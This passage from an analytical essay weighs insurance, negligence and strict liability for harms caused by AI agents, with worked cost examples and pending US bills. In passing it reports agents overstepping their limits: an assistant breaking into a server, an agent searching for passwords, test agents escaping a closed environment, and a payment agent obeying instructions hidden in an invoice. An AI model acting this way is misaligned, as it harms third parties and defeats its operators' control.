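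These policies have a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer bears. In many American professional and cyber liability policies, legal costs count towards the limit, so a long dispute over what an agent did can use up money meant for the victim.

### Would insurers make agents safer?

Insurers have improved safety before. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect their customers' boilers, because an explosion would cost the insurer money. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, cyber insurers raised prices and began requiring customers to protect logins with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. An insurer could require separate backups, narrow permissions or a list of approved bank accounts before covering an agent.

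In the ransomware example, insurers tightened their requirements only after heavy losses. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, had warned that they could repeat this mistake with AI. A year later, she said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She also said that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company benefits if insurers believe that figure, but it is consistent with the PocketOS case, in which the agent used a valid token.

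To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often losses will occur and how large they will be. Suppose a typical loss is €100,000. If one customer in a thousand suffers it each year, the insurer needs €100 from each customer to cover claims. If one in twenty does, it needs €5,000. Insurers have little claims history for AI agents from which to estimate that rate, and developers replace their models so often that last year's losses may be a poor guide to this year's.

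Without such data, an insurer cannot easily charge safer providers less. It can instead refuse cover, charge every provider more to cover the uncertainty, or demand precautions that seem sensible. Refusing cover gives a careful provider no advantage over a careless one.

#### Many losses at once

Correlated losses would remain a problem even if insurers had perfect data on individual losses. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €100,000, expects to pay €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay between €8 million and €12 million in about 95% of years, and it can plan for that.

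Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every agent fail. The expected cost is still €10 million a year, but if the failure happens, the insurer owes €1 billion that year. It would need far more capital or have to cap its total payments for a single event. One faulty update can cause many failures at once, as in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

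Insurers could spread the risk by covering customers of several model developers. This would help if one developer released a bad update, but it would help less with prompt injection, because different developers' models share that weakness.

#### Who feels the insurer's pressure?

Liability caps weaken insurers' influence over providers. If PocketOS's insurer had paid for the repairs, it could normally have taken over PocketOS's claim against Cursor. But any cap would still have applied, so on the earlier figures the insurer could have recovered no more than $2,400. An insurer in that position has more to gain from making PocketOS keep better backups than from suing Cursor.

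Better backups are worthwhile, but they do not stop agents from searching for passwords. A provider's own insurer would have more reason to demand that it stop this behavior if the provider owed more to injured customers and third parties. Compulsory insurance, which some advocates of strict liability propose, would add little pressure if the provider's liability stayed small.

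## Should providers pay even when they took reasonable care?

If every company behind Alice's assistant had been careful, negligence law would leave the losses from the break-in with the victims. Strict liability would make a company pay anyway, as EU law already does for some losses from defective products. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes this change as moving risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. Opponents fear strict liability would keep useful agents off the market and make users careless.

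### The economic argument

The legal economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in his 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. He distinguished how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does. Negligence law encourages care but largely doesn't address the amount.

Suppose an agent carries out one million tasks a year, and 1,000 of them end in an accident that costs a stranger $10,000. The provider could run a separate check on every task before the agent acts. The check costs $4 per task, or $4 million a year, and cuts accidents to 400. The check is worth running because it prevents $6 million of losses.

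Under negligence, a provider that skips the check is careless and owes $6 million for the 600 accidents the check would have prevented, so it pays $4 million for the check instead. Having taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the other 400 accidents, and the victims bear the $4 million loss. Under strict liability, the provider pays for every accident, so it also runs the check, which lowers its total cost from $10 million to $8 million.

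| With the check in place | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pays for the check | $4 million | $4 million |
| Provider pays victims | $0 | $4 million |
| Victims bear | $4 million | $0 |
| Provider's cost per task | $4 | $8 |

If competition keeps the price close to the provider's costs, a user pays $4 per task under negligence and $8 under strict liability. Under negligence, someone who values a task at $6 will buy it, although it costs society $8. Suppose 200,000 of the million tasks are like this. Under strict liability, users stop buying them and lose benefits worth $1.2 million. But the provider saves $800,000 on checks, and 80 fewer accidents save another $800,000, so society is $400,000 better off.

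This result depends on the victims being strangers. If they were customers who knew the risk, they would add the $4 expected loss to the $4 price, and the same 200,000 tasks would also stop under negligence. Herbosch makes a similar distinction between a driver who chooses a self-driving car and a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care.

A negligence rule also works only if a court can identify the precaution the provider failed to take. Suppose the provider's engineers know that $1 million of extra training would prevent another 150 accidents, which would cause $1.5 million in harm, but no outsider would think to ask about it. Under strict liability the provider would pay for the training because doing so saves it $500,000 overall, while under negligence it would have no financial reason to. For a technology with few settled safety practices, this may be a better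 argument for strict liability than the effect on price.

#### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million sells an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. A precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by $250,000 a year.

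The start-up would pay at most $50 million, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only $25,000 a year in expected payments. Under negligence, taking the precaution would free it from liability and save it $50,000 a year. Both amounts are far below the precaution's $200,000 cost, so the start-up has no financial reason to take it under either rule. Strict liability alone therefore does little to prevent the worst accidents at small companies.

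#### When other people benefit

Another complication, according to Herbosch, is that some of AI's benefits go to people who do not pay for them. Suppose a firm runs an agent that finds flaws in free software. The firm values each task at $6, and the software's other users gain $3 without paying. The task is worth $9 in total and costs society $8, so it should go ahead. But the firm will not run it under strict liability, where it faces a price of $8, though it would under negligence, where the price is $4.

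Strict liability might lead to fewer flaws being found, which is a reason to be careful with it but a weak reason to prefer negligence. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care does not pay for the accidents its agents cause. The victims bear those losses, even if they never use the software, and the firm saves the most on the agents that cause the most accidents. A government that wants more flaws found could subsidise the search for them directly.

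### The forms on offer

#### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. English law has a narrower rule, which covers dangerous things that someone brings onto land and that then escape. It comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a mill owner's new reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

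Some members of IMDA's group thought an escape was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous. The analogy suits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, because OpenAI was testing agents with hacking skills in a closed environment and they got out. It is a poor fit for Alice's assistant, because people buy such assistants to go out onto the internet. Their use also becomes harder to call unusual as more people use them. English courts also require the type of damage to be foreseeable under this rule, so the dispute over how to describe Z's loss would arise again.

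A legislature could decide by statute whether AI development is an ultra-hazardous activity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template bill that the campaign group offers to American states, would treat the development of the most advanced models this way when a model causes catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (2026), only the few companies that train or control such models would pay, not start-ups, deployers or users. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not argue that its model had acted on its own.

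These limits protect small firms from ruinous claims, but the bill would not help Z, because a longer outage is not a catastrophe. The limits also mean that a developer would be liable without fault for a disaster just large enough to qualify, while victims of a slightly smaller one would have to prove negligence or a defect.

#### Liability as for an employee

When a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver's employer has to pay even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. Some scholars want to treat AI agents the same way.

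The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule making employers liable for their employees is hard to apply to AI agents. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable, but the institute objects that this encourages judges to overlook the differences between people and AI systems. It favours giving agents legal duties, so that a person or company could be liable when an agent breached them.

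The comparison with a human works well in Alice's case. A personal assistant who broke into a server to book a fitness class would obviously have done wrong, so Z would not have to prove which tests Company Y should have run. But the comparison fails when an agent makes a mistake that no person could make, such as obeying text in an invoice that a human bookkeeper cannot see.

A court would also have to decide who the employer is. Alice gives the assistant its tasks, but Y determines how it behaves and can change that with an update. If Alice counted as the employer, she would be liable without fault for everything the assistant did in her service, even though she is a consumer who can neither train nor inspect it. Y is the more sensible choice, because it can improve the assistant and spread the cost of accidents over all its customers.

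Even then, an employer is liable only for wrongs connected to the job. The break-in probably was connected to the job, because the assistant was trying to complete Alice's booking. An agent that diverted a company's processors to mine cryptocurrency would be closer to an employee pursuing a private project.

#### One company pays first

IMDA's group considered making several companies, such as the model developer, the provider and the deployer, jointly liable without proof of fault. Dividing the compensation according to how much each had controlled could take years, so the law could name one company to pay the victim first, either because it has the money or because it is closest to the harm. Similarly, under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

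In the cold store example, the provider might pay the cheesemaker €100,000 within weeks and then try to recover €50,000 from the tool supplier and the cold store. But that provider was bankrupt, and if the cheesemaker could claim only from it, the cheesemaker would be worse off than under joint liability. The designated payer therefore needs insurance or substantial assets. A large model developer has the assets, but it would have to pursue thousands of small providers for their shares, and it might stop selling to those it considered risky. The group expected the choice of payer to be complex.

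#### Caps

A cap makes strict liability easier to insure. The group considered limiting the amount and also how far the harm may be from the agent, such as one or two steps. In Alice's case, Z would be one step away and the customers whose documents leaked perhaps two. If identity thieves used those documents to defraud a lender, the lender would be three steps away and get nothing.

A low cap on damages can remove a provider's financial reason to take precautions. If the law limited each claim in the million-task example to $5,000, the check would still cost $4 million but would save the provider only $3 million in compensation. The provider would drop the check, and 600 more people would have accidents each year. Lawmakers could prevent this by capping damages only in claims that don't depend on fault, so that a provider that skipped the check would still owe full damages for negligence.

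The Price-Anderson Act has capped the American nuclear industry's liability since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident exceeds that coverage. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. A similar pool would suit AI agents in one respect, because a single faulty model can cause losses for many companies at once. But it would be harder to require every provider to contribute, because nobody keeps a list of agents or their providers, while regulators know every reactor.

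#### Compulsory insurance and funds

Compulsory insurance could help with the start-up that had only $50 million. If it had to carry cover for $500 million, an insurer would expect to pay $500,000 a year in claims without the precaution and $250,000 with it. A discount of $250,000 on its premium would give the start-up good reason to spend $200,000 on the precaution. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up took the precaution. Many insurers now exclude AI, so a legal duty to buy cover could effectively ban agents that no insurer would accept.

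A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody can find out whose agent harmed them. Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people injured by vaccines. In the million-task example, a levy of $4 per task would cover the 400 remaining accidents. But a provider that skipped the check would save $4 per task and still pay the same levy as one that ran it. The fund would need to charge careless providers more or recover its payments from them.

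### The scholars' positions

Gabriel Weil, who warned that some acts of agents might leave no one liable, has argued for strict liability since his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. A judge cannot fault a company for omitting a precaution that nobody has invented yet. But the company can delay a release, sell a less capable model or spend more on safety research, and it has more reason to do so if it must pay for the harm even when it was not negligent.

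Weil also addresses disasters so large that no company could pay for them. He proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took such a risk. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $1 million but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster was $10 million, and a court could add that amount to the award so that the company would pay for the risk while it was still solvent.

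The probability is hard to estimate. Two honest experts could put it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would change the addition from $100 million to $1 million. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the addition reaches that ratio even with the middle estimate.

Paul Ohm's proposal of strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries is easier to apply. Insurers have long priced injuries, and an agent can usually physically hurt fewer people than the number whose money or data it can reach. The limit also makes economic sense. When a company loses business during an outage, some of its customers go to a competitor, so part of its loss is the competitor's gain. A provider that paid for the whole loss would pay more than the accident cost society.

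However, losing money to identity thieves can be devastating for a customer. Ohm's rule would change nothing for Z's customers. Weil's reasoning could cover them, because the economic argument for making the provider pay does not require a physical injury.

Herbosch also uses economic analysis but concludes that AI agents largely resemble traditional products. On this view, tort law needs targeted changes rather than a new regime. The changes would address systems that are especially complex or opaque, or whose benefits go largely to people who do not pay. One suggested change is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would introduce strict liability for some failures, because American law makes a company liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Defining "inadequate" would be hard. A bad weld can be identified because it departs from the maker's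 own drawings, but as IMDA's group noted, nobody can state how many examples a model needs for proper training.

Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to causation in medical malpractice, where a court often cannot know whether better treatment would have cured the patient. Many American states let such a patient collect damages for the lost chance of a cure. If courts applied that rule to agents, and better testing had a 40% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss, the victim would receive $4,000 instead of nothing.

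Herbosch's analysis covers existing and foreseeable AI, which the article describes as performing specific tasks. The analysis is convincing for an agent that only reads invoices. But an assistant that can do almost anything on a computer is harder to compare to a traditional product, because its maker cannot list the ways customers will use it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce finds existing law sufficient, as does the majority of IMDA's group in many cases. People who hold this view can point out that strict liability would not end the hard disputes. Z would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, and the companies would still argue over who should pay. Judges can also adapt negligence law as cases arise, for instance by letting a jury infer carelessness when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. That would help Z against a provider with poor records.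 But a provider that could show thorough testing would rebut the inference, and Z would again bear the loss.

### Where the Singapore group divided

IMDA's group did not agree on whether strict liability suits agents. Supporters stressed that victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training, design and deployment. They also expected that clearer rules would give users confidence, and that providers would define their products more narrowly and build better safeguards.

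Opponents worried that liability would have no clear limit because an agent, unlike an explosion, can harm people anywhere, in ways that are hard to predict. Companies unwilling to accept that risk might stay out of some markets. In the economic model, such withdrawals are desirable when an activity's costs exceed its benefits. But a company that cannot estimate its liability may also withdraw agents that are worth having, which is a good argument for a cap on liability.

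Some members objected that strict liability treats companies that invest in testing and safeguards the same as companies that do not. However, the careful company pays less. In the million-task example, it pays $8 million and the careless one pays $10 million. The objection is stronger when applied to reputation, since customers cannot tell from a judgment made without a finding of fault which company was careful. Other members replied that a careful company should pay anyway, because it deployed the agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

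The group also feared that users would become careless if someone else always paid. Suppose users could prevent 100 of the 400 remaining accidents by reading the agent's warnings, which would take time worth $200,000. They should read them, because those accidents cost $1 million. But if the provider compensates every stranger the agent harms, an impatient user gains by clicking past the warnings. The provider could have a right to recover its payment from such a user, but suing an individual over $10,000 would seldom be worthwhile. Pausing the agent or closing the user's account would be cheaper.

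The opposite danger is a rule that makes users bear all the losses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear losses from errors they could not have foreseen, such as errors after a prompt injection. Allowing providers to recover losses only from users who ignored a specific, understandable warning would address both concerns.

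The group discussed compromises that would apply strict liability only to high-risk uses, only up to a cap, or only where companies deal with consumers. A consumers-only rule could cover Alice's assistant but would probably exclude the bicycle workshop and the furniture company. Another compromise is to presume that the provider was careless unless it proves otherwise. This would help victims who cannot obtain the provider's records, but a provider with good evidence that it took reasonable care would still avoid liability.

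Governments could also offer companies immunity from lawsuits in return for audits and disclosure. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares this approach with imposing liability and calls for research on combining different approaches. Immunity would give companies a reason to reveal problems they might otherwise hide from future claimants. But anyone hurt by an agent that had passed its audit might have no claim against the company, and might get no compensation unless a fund paid it.

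### The CLAIM Act and the Senate's duty of care

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Members of Congress publish discussion drafts like this one to collect comments before introducing a bill.

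Such a rule would relieve Z of its hardest task, proving that better testing would have prevented the break-in. Z's compensation would still depend on whether the final law covered lost business and whether it counted Y, and not just the company that trained the model, as a developer. If only the model developer had to pay, Y would have less reason to add safeguards, unless the developer could recover part of the money from Y.

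A draft Senate bill would instead create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text by 14 September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

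A duty of care is a fault standard, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would have met it even if a disaster followed. The duty could still help some victims, because Congress would have settled whether the developer owed anyone a duty. That benefit depends on whether victims can sue for a breach or only the government can enforce the duty. The draft would probably not cover Alice's case, because its duty concerns catastrophes.

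Other proposals also rely on fault. The Hawley-Murphy hacking bill would not hold a developer liable if it had reasonable safeguards. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In Alice's case, Y and Z would again argue about whether the harm was foreseeable.

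### Overriding state law

Most American liability law is state law, which Congress can override. The Senate duty-of-care draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026, would also override them, but only for three years. Mollenkamp explains that this three-year override concerns the development of AI models, not their use or deployment.

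That distinction is hard to apply to California's AB 316, which bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using its autonomy as a defense. When a victim sues both the model developer and the deployer over the same accident, the override might let only the developer use that defense.

In exchange, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders. These rules could prevent accidents, but a civil penalty normally goes to the government rather than to the victim.

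A federal statute that overrides state "laws" does not necessarily remove negligence claims, which come mostly from judges' decisions. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a man sue over his wife's death in a boating accident, although a federal statute overrode any conflicting state "law or regulation" on boat safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices barred negligence claims. Whether Z has any claim could therefore depend on whether an AI bill overrides state "laws" or "requirements".

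The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is more explicit. The text reproduced on congress.wiki would override state-law claims over errors that professionals make while using AI, if the AI's developer qualifies for the bill's immunity. If a radiologist missed a tumour because of a flaw in such a developer's software, the patient could sue the radiologist but normally not the developer. Claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation or non-professional use would still be allowed. Blackburn's draft, by contrast, would let states give people greater protection, though it would override certain state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg thinks general consumer protection laws may largely survive it.

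### Is it coherent to rely on lawsuits?

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would be more effective. President Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

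A serious argument for this preference comes from a 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation, in which Shavell reasoned that lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than officials do. AI developers plausibly do know more, because they can test models that no regulator has seen. Axios similarly describes liability as a reason for companies to find risks and build protections before release.

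But Shavell also found that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims would probably not succeed in suing them. The start-up with $50 million is an example of the first problem. Z is an example of the second, because it may be unable to prove a duty of care, carelessness or a recoverable type of loss. If a company's lawyers expect to win, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to change.

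Bessent's statement that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" is closer to strict liability than to current law. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that nobody yet knows whether the law requires AI companies to stop their models from contributing to harm. If it does not, the law would have to change to produce the liability Bessent wants.

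The White House's policy framework of March 2026 also advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum. Read broadly, that exemption would cover the theft carried out through instructions hidden in the bicycle workshop's invoice. The company that built the payment agent could then avoid paying for the theft, even if it had carelessly left out a list of approved accounts.

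The administration could make its position consistent by leaving state negligence claims in place and limiting the exemption to misuse that reasonable safeguards would not have stopped. It would still have to decide who bears the losses when nobody was careless. It could support strict liability for at least some of those losses, as Weil and Ohm do, or accept that the victims bear them. Many legal systems let victims bear such losses in other accidents, but doing so here would contradict the promise that AI's creators will pay for the harm it causes.
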